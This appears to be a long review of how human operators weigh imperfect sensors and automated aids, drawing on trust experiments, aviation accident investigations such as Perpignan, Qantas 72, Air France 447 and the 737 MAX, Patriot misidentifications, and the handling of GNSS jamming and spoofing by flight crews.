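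This can't be the whole explanation, because Foyle's participants could see that one of the images was poor and apparently still gave it too much weight. They also had to compare two separate screens to detect a target, whereas participants in the sight-and-touch experiment estimated the size of one ridge that they saw and felt in the same place. Either of these differences might matter, and the experiments do not isolate them.

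Even perception becomes less efficient as the number of sources grows. Observers' sensitivity to repeated samples of the same thing improved as much as the ideal rule predicts with up to five samples, but less than it predicts with seven. Jones also describes a study in which people judging the average size of a set of objects benefited from having two or four objects, but not significantly from having eight. He suggests that limited attention or memory may be responsible, or that people switch to a simpler rule when there is too much to combine. The same limits could explain why people weighted Elvers's gauges by quality only when there were three.

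When people weight their senses well, they are responding to noise, but a sensor can be precise and still wrong. A ventriloquist's audience sees the dummy's mouth clearly and locates sounds less precisely, so the voice seems to come from the dummy. A false satellite position on a chart may likewise be as steady and sharp as a true one, and an operator who relied on how noisy each source looked would trust it more than a genuine radar echo that jumps about.

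### One reliability for each source, or one for the whole system

Operators need a separate opinion of each input to discount the right one. Researchers call this component-specific trust. In system-wide trust, a person instead forms one overall opinion and applies it to everything on the panel.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while they steered a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system instead of evaluating each aid separately.

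Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges because people might not bother to distinguish between only two. Each aid was either 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Participants performed better overall when they received information and feedback about the aids. But the recommendations they accepted still showed mostly system-wide trust, meaning that they did not treat the aids very differently.

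Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, used a larger sample and recorded where people looked. Their 96 participants each monitored three automated displays, which were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. Participants divided their attention roughly equally among the three throughout the experiment. If the displays handled equal numbers of cases, the least reliable one would produce six times as many errors as the most reliable one, so someone looking for errors would watch it far more closely.

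They also caught a similar share of the automation's failures on each display. They overlooked about two and a half times as many misses as false alarms, and did worse when the workload was high. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people trust the system as a whole by default. The eye movements fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because a person can look at two displays equally often and still believe one more than the other. An operator may also keep looking at a reliable display for other reasons, such as to follow what is happening there.

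In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez and colleagues (2022) say it is still unresolved whether people distinguish between the parts of an automated system. In their example, a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may distrust only that function or may come to distrust the car's other driver aids too.

In these experiments, one aid's errors gave participants no reason to doubt another, but real instruments sometimes share a fault. On Aeroperú flight 603, it would have been correct to distrust every instrument that used the blocked ports. Distrust becomes a mistake when it extends to a source that doesn't share the fault, such as a radio altimeter. It is also a mistake when it outlasts the fault, as when pilots continue to distrust terrain warnings after false satellite positions have set them off.

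Operators need to know which sources depend on each other to discount them selectively. A panel that groups instruments by what they measure may obscure this, because it puts two altimeters that share an air supply side by side and may put an independent check somewhere else. Grouping instruments by source would make shared faults easier to see but readings of the same quantity harder to compare.

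### Learning from experience

People might learn to weight each source correctly if they could watch it for long enough. Most studies find that with experience, people adjust their weights in the right direction, but by too little.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who did a colour task much like Bartlett and McCarley's. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest.

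Holland and colleagues measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer. When the aid was right 50 per cent of the time on a question with two answers, it was no better than guessing, so participants should have ignored it. When it was right 100 per cent of the time, they should have switched to its answer every time they disagreed. The reported trends amount to a rise in reliance of roughly 10 percentage points in one group and a fall of roughly 15 in the other, which are small changes given that the aid's reliability changed by 50 points. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant by itself.

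Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten trials, and these ratings hardly changed in either group. A company that surveyed its pilots about their trust in a system could therefore miss a change in how they used it. Final answers became more accurate as the aid improved and less accurate as it got worse, but that is weak evidence of learning. Someone who kept copying the aid at the same rate would also be right more often when the aid was better.

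Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing. Operators often lack it too, because a 200 m navigation error in open water may leave no sign. The participants were also online workers with no experience of the task, so trained operators might adapt faster.

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin gave researchers a way to describe this sluggishness. A person with an aid needs less evidence to report a target when the aid has reported one, and more when it hasn't. If targets are present half the time, the person's d′ is 2 and the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, the ideal adjustment is about 1.1 standard deviations of the evidence in either direction. Later studies suggest that people adjust in the right direction but by too little.

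With a poor aid, this reluctance does less harm. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, argues that people use poor aids more efficiently than better ones because the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. Foyle's finding that people gave a poor display too much weight seems to conflict with this, but the two tasks differed. In the thesis, people combined an aid's verdict with their own judgment, which they may favour. Foyle's participants combined two external images, so they had no such reason to prefer one.

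Ability and workload also affect how much people use an unreliable source. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, simulated a display for tracking vessels around the user's own ship. At each update, users had to match new signals to known targets and ignore spurious ones. They could do this themselves or assign targets to an automatic tracker, which searched the area around each target's last position and chose the most likely signal. Such a tracker loses fast or erratic vessels if its search area is too small, and may attach the wrong signal to a target if the area is too large.

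Participants used the tracker more as it became more reliable, but they also considered how well they could track targets by hand. When there were more targets, most participants left targets with the tracker continuously, whatever its reliability. That can be sensible, since a mediocre tracker is better than no tracking, and participants could take a target back if the tracker lost it. But some participants failed to recognise a reliable tracker's errors even when they had feedback and enough time to correct them.

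McFadden and colleagues also describe a 1988 experiment by Morris and colleagues in which an aid identified targets better than people did in open water but worse in narrow channels. An operator could in principle learn this pattern and use the aid only in open water. Most participants preferred to decide for themselves when to use the aid, although performance was better when the software decided. People may value control for reasons other than accuracy.

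Learning how reliable an input is becomes even harder when it rarely fails. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm in that time. Only 34 per cent of participants identified the miss, and 67 per cent identified the false alarm. Those who overlooked a failure could not learn from it that the feed was less reliable than it seemed.

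Aircraft instruments fail far less often than this. If altimeter A fails on one flight in 10,000 and altimeter B on one in 1,000, a pilot who makes 5,000 flights can expect B to fail about five times and may never see A fail. B's failures would probably come years apart and on different aircraft, so the pilot would learn more about which altimeter to doubt from maintenance records than from experience.

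## Whether operators catch sensor faults that automatic checks miss

The best evidence on how trained operators handle real sensor failures comes from accident investigations, because experimenters cannot wait for instruments to fail on aircraft in service. Flight recorders preserve much of the sensor data, and investigators can often use it to work out what the crew saw. Six cases, five from civil aviation and one from air defence, involve false readings or false identifications that automatic checks accepted, missed or left for people to resolve.

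### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

Four of the cases concern false readings of angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall, or suddenly lose lift. An Airbus A320 measures the angle with three small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. Its computers use the measurements to run protections that normally stop pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall.

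In November 2008 a crew from XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan to check an A320's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack vanes, and water had got inside them. David and Sartorius (2011), investigators for the BEA, France's air accident bureau, describe the accident in *Hands across the sea*. The water froze during the cruise, and two of the three vanes stuck at nearly the same angle. Albright (2016), who reprints long extracts from the BEA's final report, gives the readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were normal for cruise, so a working vane would have given a similar one at that point.

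The *Interim Report* (2015) on a similar failure, by the German investigation agency BFU, describes how the A320 family compares its vanes. The flight computers average all three readings and reject any unit that differs from the average by more than a threshold. As long as units 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers use only those two in their calculations and the third as a check.

Suppose vanes 1 and 2 freeze at 4 degrees and the aircraft slows until the true angle is 16 degrees:

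average = (4 + 4 + 16) ÷ 3 = 8 degrees

Each frozen vane is 4 degrees from the average, and the working one is 8 degrees away. When two vanes stick at the same value, the working vane is always twice as far from the average, so the test will reject it first. According to Albright's extracts, the monitoring at Perpignan gave no warning because the two vanes had frozen at almost the same time and angle.

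The crew had little chance of seeing the fault directly, because the A320 does not normally display angle of attack, which the BEA's report describes as "not a piloting parameter". Pilots see a speed scale on which the computers mark the lowest safe speeds. With the vanes stuck, these marks were too low and stayed in proportion to the aircraft's current speed, so the aircraft could never slow down enough to reach them. A mark at 70 per cent of the current speed, for example, would show 116 knots when the aircraft was flying at 166, and 69 knots at 99.

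The one automatic clue was a message on a cockpit keyboard unit to check the gross weight. It appeared because one computer's estimate of the aircraft's weight, based on the angle of attack, differed from another's, which subtracted the fuel used from the take-off weight. This was a working example of analytical redundancy, but the message referred to the weight and not the vanes, and the crew did not notice it.

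A manual check might have exposed the fault. NigelOnDraft and vilas (2015), two members of a pilots' forum, discuss a BEA report passage about a test manual that this crew was not using. Before a low-speed check, the manual requires pilots to steady the aircraft at a lower speed, record all three angles and compare them with the aircraft's attitude. A slower aircraft has to fly at a larger angle, so two readings that had stayed at about 4 degrees would have looked wrong.

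The crew tested the stall protections during the approach, at about 3,000 feet and without a briefing on the minimum speeds. Airbus's manual requires that briefing and a minimum of 10,000 feet for the test, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA report. The aircraft slowed to 107 knots, its correct minimum speed, while the pilots waited for a protection that could not trigger. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots, the third vane set off the stall warning. If the crew had written down 107 knots as the speed at which to stop, they could have ended the test without knowing anything about the vanes.

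The captain applied full power and pushed the nose down. As the aircraft rolled, its airspeed readings diverged. The computers treated this as a failure of all three air data units and switched to a basic control mode without automatic trim while the tail was trimmed fully nose-up. A message to trim by hand appeared, but nobody did so. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning, and all seven people on board died.

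The pilots had no training for this type of flight, so the accident does not show how well an ordinary crew would have done. The BEA made recommendations on such flights, equipment testing, recovery from an approaching stall, and what happens when control systems change mode. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring new control software on the A320 family that better detects blocked vanes, including several blocked at once.

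### A similar failure with an hour to solve it

In November 2014 another crew survived a fault similar to the one at Perpignan, partly because they had enough height and time. Two vanes froze on their Airbus A321 after it took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. The computers were using a frozen value of about 4.5 degrees, which was too large, whereas the false angle at Perpignan was too small. The angle at which the protection activates decreases as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and during the climb it fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers therefore pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

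The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, but then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the third unit, the only one with a working vane. A fault message also named the third sensor.

The crew confirmed their airspeed was correct by comparing it with the handbook values for the aircraft's pitch and engine power. They found no procedure that fitted the situation, and resetting two computers did not help. They then exchanged written messages with the airline's engineers, who suggested switching off the third unit if necessary. The crew tried this, saw no improvement and switched it back on.

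The aircraft had automatically sent all three angle readings to the ground. The engineers studied them and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen. The crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they changed to a mode without the stall protection. Normal handling returned 55 minutes after the crew disconnected the autopilot.

People found the fault in this case because someone could examine the separate inputs, which supports showing those inputs to operators. But identifying the bad pair took nearly an hour and help from the ground, and the crew first switched off the wrong unit. An immediate vote between the sensors had given the same wrong answer.

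Airbus responded with a procedure in which the crew disables the protection by switching off any two of the three air data units if the aircraft keeps pitching down. Pilots can follow it without identifying the frozen vanes. They only need to recognise a symptom, which is much easier than working out which of three hidden readings is correct. The European regulator had already published a similar emergency procedure for some aircraft in the family (EASA, 2012). Its later directive, *ATA 34*, covers replacement of the sensors.

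### The spikes that upset Qantas flight 72

A single faulty unit can also mislead a system with two good ones if its errors follow a pattern that the filter doesn't catch. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of its three air data units began sending false values. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the unit probably labelled the value of one measurement as another at irregular intervals. It marked the false angles of attack as valid.

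The flight computers normally used the average of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2, and used the third to help check for errors. According to extracts from the ATSB's interim report in two pilots' forum threads, *AF447* and *AF 447 Thread No. 5*, the computers sampled the angles about 20 times a second, compared each with the middle value of the three, and rejected a sensor if the difference lasted more than one second. For shorter errors, they replaced the current angle with the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

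| Time after the first spike | What unit 1 sent | What the computers did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A false high angle | Started using the last good value |
| Less than 1 second | A normal angle again | Kept using the last good value, and did not reject unit 1 |
| 1.2 seconds | A second false high angle | Stopped using the last good value and accepted the new one |

FlightGlobal explains that the computers treated the second spike as valid data when the 1.2 seconds ended. Another forum extract from the investigation, posted by framer in *Airbus crash/training flight*, shows that the first recorded spike jumped from 2.1 to 50.6 degrees and back. If a spike of that size got through while sensor 2 read 2.1 degrees, the average would be about 26 degrees, which would look like a deep stall. The computers moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down, with 4 degrees coming from the stall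 protection and 6 from another function that counters a rising nose.

Using the median of the three angle-of-attack readings, 50.6, 2.1 and 2.1 degrees, would have removed the spike. But sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can correctly give different readings when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, so Airbus had processed angle of attack differently from other measurements. Its method allowed for this difference but could fail if two spikes occurred at the wrong times.

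The crew had about two minutes between the first false data and the dive. They heard stall and overspeed warnings and saw a stream of caution messages. Airspeed and altitude fluctuated on the captain's display but not on the first officer's or the standby instruments. The ATSB describes how the captain correctly doubted his own display and used the others. This did not stop the flight computers from using the faulty unit. None of the messages at that point suggested a problem with the flight controls.

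The nose then dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt towards the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first, while the crew was still working through the messages.

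The elevators moved before any pilot could have analysed the spike. But an early message reported a fault in the part of unit 1 that measures attitude. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews who saw such a message to switch off both parts of the unit. Doing so on the accident flight could have removed the bad angle data before the dive. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records two revisions to this procedure, one for cases where the indicator lights did not come on and another after the same fault appeared on a second Qantas aircraft that December.

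Airbus also replaced the filter. The new version still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit's angle readings keep jumping, the filter rejects that unit for the rest of the flight. Peer reviews, simulations and a safety assessment in the early 1990s had missed the gap in the original filter.

### Air France 447 and the missing diagnosis

On Air France flight 447, the automatic check detected the fault, but the crew had to find the cause. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the BEA's 2012 final report, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that the aircraft uses to measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the airspeed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the controls changed to a mode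 without stall protection.

The crew noticed quickly, and one pilot said within about 20 seconds that they had lost the speeds. The airspeed on the captain's display was wrong for only 29 seconds. When airspeed readings are unreliable, the standard procedure is to set a known pitch and engine power, which together keep the aircraft at a safe speed whatever the instruments show. The crew never began this procedure. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled about a minute after the autopilot had disconnected. It hit the sea less than three and a half minutes later, and everyone on board died.

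The BEA listed the lack of a clear display of the conflicting airspeeds among the factors in the accident. The crew saw messages about the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the changed control mode, but none that named the cause. The BEA's list of messages the aircraft sent to the ground includes a warning that the air data units disagreed. The ground station received it at 02:12:51, 2 minutes and 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling.

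The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. It later stopped, because the system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the speed rose and the warning returned. The crew may have had reason to doubt the warning, since false warnings are common when air data fail, as they were on Qantas flight 72.

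European regulators required airlines to replace the type of probe that had blocked, and pilots received more training in flying by hand at high altitude. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display that pilots can read directly. A working display would have shown the Air France crew that their angle of attack was far above the angle at which the wing stalls.

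An alert that sensors disagree does not always identify the cause. On the A320, the same alert can result from conflicting airspeeds or conflicting angles of attack, and the crew has to determine which. The ATSB examined this alert after an incident in 2015, and Airbus decided to remove a line from the status page that warned of a risk of false stall warnings. The line had encouraged pilots to discount an alarm that was very likely correct. Airbus considered the failures behind the line theoretical and wanted crews to trust the stall warning if they traced the alert to conflicting angles of attack.

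Diagnosis is simpler when one reading clearly differs from two others. *A320, vicinity Perth Australia, 2015* describes a captain who noticed his airspeed reading falling as the aircraft descended through about 10,000 feet. He compared the three airspeed indicators, found his lower than the other two, and switched it to the third air data unit, which restored a correct reading. The comparison worked because the other two readings were correct. He could not have assumed this if all three probes had been at risk from the same ice.

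### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a new control function on Boeing's 737 MAX, moved the tail's stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high. It took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two vanes, so it could not catch a false reading by comparing them. False readings led to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

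On the Lion Air aircraft, a miscalibrated replacement vane on the left side read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators wrote in their 2019 final report that a stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and that messages showed the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to lower the nose for up to about nine seconds at a time. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they released them. MCAS restarted more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off.

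A message that the angle-of-attack vanes disagreed would have identified the faulty measurement. On the earlier 737-800, this message appears when the two vanes' readings differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds, according to a BEA explanation in Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. Boeing intended the message to be standard on the MAX too, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that it was inoperative on more than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known of the error since 2017.

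The missing message also mattered before the flight. According to the Indonesian report, earlier crews could not record an alert they never saw, so mechanics lacked a clue that would have led them to the vane. The message might have helped less in the air, because it does not identify which vane is wrong or mention the stabiliser, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the nose-down movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. The House committee described a 2012 simulator session in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds, and Boeing classed the result as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) criticised Boeing's tests because they simulated the movement without the other alarms that a failed vane would cause.

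The Ethiopian crew knew more about MCAS because Boeing had issued guidance after the first crash. Soon after take-off, their left vane read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. They switched off the stabiliser's motor as the guidance required, but could not then turn the trim wheel by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying too fast. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The crew knew what had gone wrong, but the remedy needed either more strength than they had or a lower speed.

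Under the revised design, the computers compare both vanes and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Disabling MCAS when the vanes disagree is safer than guessing which one is right, provided that pilots can fly without it.

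### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war

The Patriot air defence system's errors in 2003 were in identifying objects, not in locating them. On 23 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The radar had tracked a real aircraft, but the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

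The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, including many Iraq did not have. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew made an independent check by sending the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and received no reply. But the battery lacked the codes for one type of query, and the Tornado's own equipment had probably failed. The lack of a reply was therefore no evidence of a missile, though it seemed to support that classification. The crew had also trained to recognise general types of threat and had not practised spotting false alarms.

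A January 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on even one sortie in 4,500, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. Many sorties never came near a battery, but crews still had a strong reason to doubt an isolated missile symbol.

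The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that giving people control is not enough if they lack the expertise to use it. An operator who must approve each launch, but has only a minute to decide and only the software's own symbol to judge by, will probably approve most of them.

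### What operators could have done in the time they had

The cases differ in how long operators had and in what they could have learned from their displays.

| Case | Time from the first false data | Best clue available to the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Perpignan | About 40 minutes to the stall warning | A message to check the aircraft's weight |
| A321 from Bilbao | About 8 minutes to the dive, then 55 to find a remedy | All three angles, read by engineers on the ground |
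| Qantas 72 | 2 minutes to the first dive | Steady readings on the other displays |
| Air France 447 | About 1 minute to the stall | Known values of pitch and engine power |
| Lion Air 610 | About 12 minutes, the whole flight | Steady readings on the other displays |
| Tornado and Patriot | About 1 minute to decide | No reply to an electronic query, which was misleading |

When two bad sensors outvote a good one, extra time alone does not help operators detect the error. The Perpignan crew had 40 minutes but no reason to suspect a problem. An operator can detect the error only by checking a source outside the vote, such as a minimum speed calculated from the aircraft's weight. Better software can check for vanes that stay still when they should move, but it needs another measurement to determine when they should be moving.

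If the software detects a conflict it cannot resolve, the crew needs a safe action it can take before diagnosing the fault. Setting a known pitch and power would have kept the Air France aircraft flying, and switching off any two air data units would have restored control of the A321 in minutes. These procedures are less precise than removing the one faulty input, but the crew is less likely to make things worse by choosing wrongly.

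Some faults take effect before a person can respond, as on Qantas flight 72. In such cases, operators can only switch off a suspect source beforehand or limit the damage afterwards. Engineers have to prevent the sudden movement, by making the filter reject the false data or by limiting how far one function can move the controls. This supports having software respond first in fast systems, although in both the Qantas and Boeing cases software also turned a sensor fault into a dive.

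### The corrections that nobody investigates

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often operators succeed. Suppose sensor faults slip past automatic checks on 100 flights and crews handle the fault safely on 90 of them. If investigators examine all ten failures but only one in 30 of the successes, their files will contain ten failures and three successes. Crews succeeded on 90 per cent of the flights, but a reader of the files would put the figure at 23 per cent.

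On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty vane. The captain compared his display with the standby instruments, decided that his own side was wrong and gave control to the first officer. When the nose kept dropping, the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, and they flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot was in the cockpit, which may have helped. The crew's written report left out the shaking control column and the switch they had used, and the public learned of their successful correction only because the aircraft crashed the next day.

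The BEA partly corrected for this problem after Air France 447. Its *Interim Report n°2*, published in December 2009, includes a study of other airspeed losses on A330s and A340s in cruise. Investigators had crew reports and recorded data for 13 of them. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents, and all the aircraft landed safely. These flights suggest that the fault was usually survivable.

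But in the same study, four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the recordings did not suggest that any crew had carried out the immediate steps of the procedure. The aircraft mostly stayed in steady flight until the airspeed readings returned. A safe landing therefore does not prove that the operator diagnosed the fault, and a success rate based only on outcomes would include faults that cleared by themselves.

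Accident evidence is also biased against software. Investigators found only one case of the A330's old filter causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The air data unit had produced the same kind of fault on two other flights without an upset, including one on the same aircraft in 2006. The filter must also have removed many brief errors that nobody had reason to report, so counting accidents can't settle the argument for either side.

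*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, published in 2013 by a US working group of regulators, airlines and manufacturers, combined accident and incident reports with observers' records of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. It found that pilots frequently deal with malfunctions and other risks before harm occurs, which is good evidence that accident files understate what crews contribute. But the finding covers problems of every kind, so it does not give a success rate for sensor faults that automatic checks have missed.

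A more direct measure would start with the faults. After the 2014 incident, several sources gave the BFU analyses of recorded airline flights, meant to show how often individual vanes had stuck at a wrong value. The analyses used different algorithms, not all of whose details the BFU knew, but they included flights on which nothing else went wrong. They could help establish how common stuck vanes are, but not how often pilots noticed one, because a pilot who checks a second instrument and decides to ignore the first may leave no trace in the data.

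## How flight crews and ships' officers handle false satellite positions

Crews somewhere in the world receive bad satellite navigation data every day, whereas two angle-of-attack vanes rarely freeze at the same time. No other current problem makes so many operators discount a false input.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, uses data recorded on aircraft to track how often they lose GPS signal. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) gives 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures count jamming better than spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a false signal may never register a loss. IATA is still developing a separate measure of spoofing.

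The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) named 49 airspace regions, from Helsinki to Mogadishu and Bangkok, as having the most interference in the 30 days to 25 November 2026. It marked ten of them for spoofing. The list relies on the positions that aircraft broadcast, each with a quality grade from 0 to 11. Many poor grades in one area suggest jamming. To find spoofing, EASA looks for aircraft that seem to move at impossible speeds, so a false track at a believable speed could escape the test.

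Crew reports are a less consistent measure. European safety analysts have received so many that they now let airlines skip reporting jamming that did not affect safety, although they still want every case of spoofing reported.

### Why crews notice jamming sooner than spoofing

Cockpit alerts don't distinguish jamming from spoofing, according to EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (July 2026). Jamming is usually obvious at once because functions that need the satellites stop working. A spoofed receiver keeps supplying a position, and its internal consistency check can pass if all the false signals agree.

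A sudden jump of 50 nautical miles on the map is easy to see, but a small or gradual shift is not. The crew can compare the satellite position with the position from the aircraft's inertial system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track movement from a known starting point. The inertial error grows during the flight, and a common limit for airliners is 2 nautical miles per hour of flight. A difference of 10 miles is therefore strong evidence of a fault one hour after take-off, but much weaker evidence after five hours, when the inertial position could itself be 10 miles out.

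Many aircraft also use satellite positions to correct the inertial ones. If the navigation computer accepts a false correction, the inertial position may then match the false satellite position. Some computers prioritize satellite data even when the inertial and ground-radio positions are valid, according to the international pilots' federation's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (IFALPA, 2025).

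Crews may also mistake interference for an equipment fault. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, writes that crews may not know at first whether a problem affects only their own aircraft or the wider airspace. Switching to a second receiver may solve the problem if the first is broken, but will probably not help if both receive the same false signals.

### One false position inside the aircraft

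Suppose an aircraft is flying at 9,000 feet over a plain, and its receivers accept a false time and a false position 30 nautical miles to the east, among mountains 11,000 feet high. The table shows where the false data can go, though the details vary between aircraft types.

| Function | Possible effect of the false data | After the crew deselects satellite input in the navigation computer |
|---|---|---|
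| Navigation computer | It places the aircraft off its route, and the autopilot may turn to "correct" this | It uses inertial and ground-radio positions, which may already contain the error |
| Map | The aircraft's symbol appears 30 miles too far east | The symbol follows the new calculation, but the terrain picture may stay shifted |
| Clock | Fuel calculations go wrong, and computers may discard text messages from controllers | The clock may still take its time from the satellites |
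| Terrain warning | It orders a climb away from mountains 30 miles away | It still uses the satellite position |
| Surveillance broadcast | Controllers and other aircraft receive the false position | It still sends the satellite position |
| Runway-overrun warning | It may misjudge the runway remaining at landing | It may still use the satellite position |

One switch does not remove a false satellite position from every system (last column). According to IFALPA, the forward-looking part of the terrain warning takes its position directly from the satellite receiver and compares it with a stored map of the ground. Deselecting satellite input in the navigation computer does not change that direct input, so the crew can see a corrected map while the terrain warning still uses the false position.

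An older part of the terrain warning system uses the radio altimeter, which doesn't need satellites. On many aircraft, pilots can switch off the look-ahead part and keep the older one. But the radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below the aircraft, so the older part may give little warning of a steep mountain ahead.

The look-ahead warning may also fail to sound when the aircraft is approaching the mountains but the false position puts it over the plain. The crew therefore can't treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the route is clear.

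A controller whose screen relies on an aircraft's own position broadcast may repeat the false position to pilots who ask where they are. The crew of Aeroperú flight 603 had the same problem with altitude. Radar that times its own echoes from the aircraft provides an independent position. EASA tells air traffic services to make sure their surveillance can withstand interference.

### Effects that continue after the interference

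A satellite receiver can remain unreliable after the aircraft leaves the area of interference. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes. A crew could encounter spoofing in cruise and still have a false position during the approach to an airport where nobody else reports a problem.

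Stored data can make the error last longer. If a false satellite position has corrupted the inertial position, reselecting the receiver may not correct it, and many inertial systems can realign fully only when the aircraft is stationary. IFALPA warns that the effects may appear even on the next flight. It asks crews to record suspected interference in the technical log so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground.

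### What the guidance asks crews to do

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its guide to satellite navigation interference in December 2025 and revised it heavily in version 1.1, dated March 2026. The *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide* (Beauchamp, 2026) is not a regulation, and it notes that its generic advice may not fit a particular aircraft. The European bulletin is also advisory, and both documents leave much of the detail to manufacturers.

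Before departure, crews read the notices about expected interference and check that they can complete the flight without satellite navigation. EASA wants airlines to confirm that the backup equipment works and does not depend on satellite signals. Airlines should also allow fuel for longer approaches and holding. Some crews carry tablet maps of recent interference, but these are not live, and an unmarked area may still have interference.

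In flight, crews look for readings that conflict. Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA's signs of interference include time shifts, position disagreements, odd movements on the map and false terrain warnings. The European guidance adds abnormal differences between airspeed and ground speed. With a true airspeed of 450 knots and a forecast tailwind of 30 knots, the ground speed should be about 480 knots. A displayed ground speed of 300 knots would imply a headwind of 150 knots, so either the forecast or the satellite data must be badly wrong.

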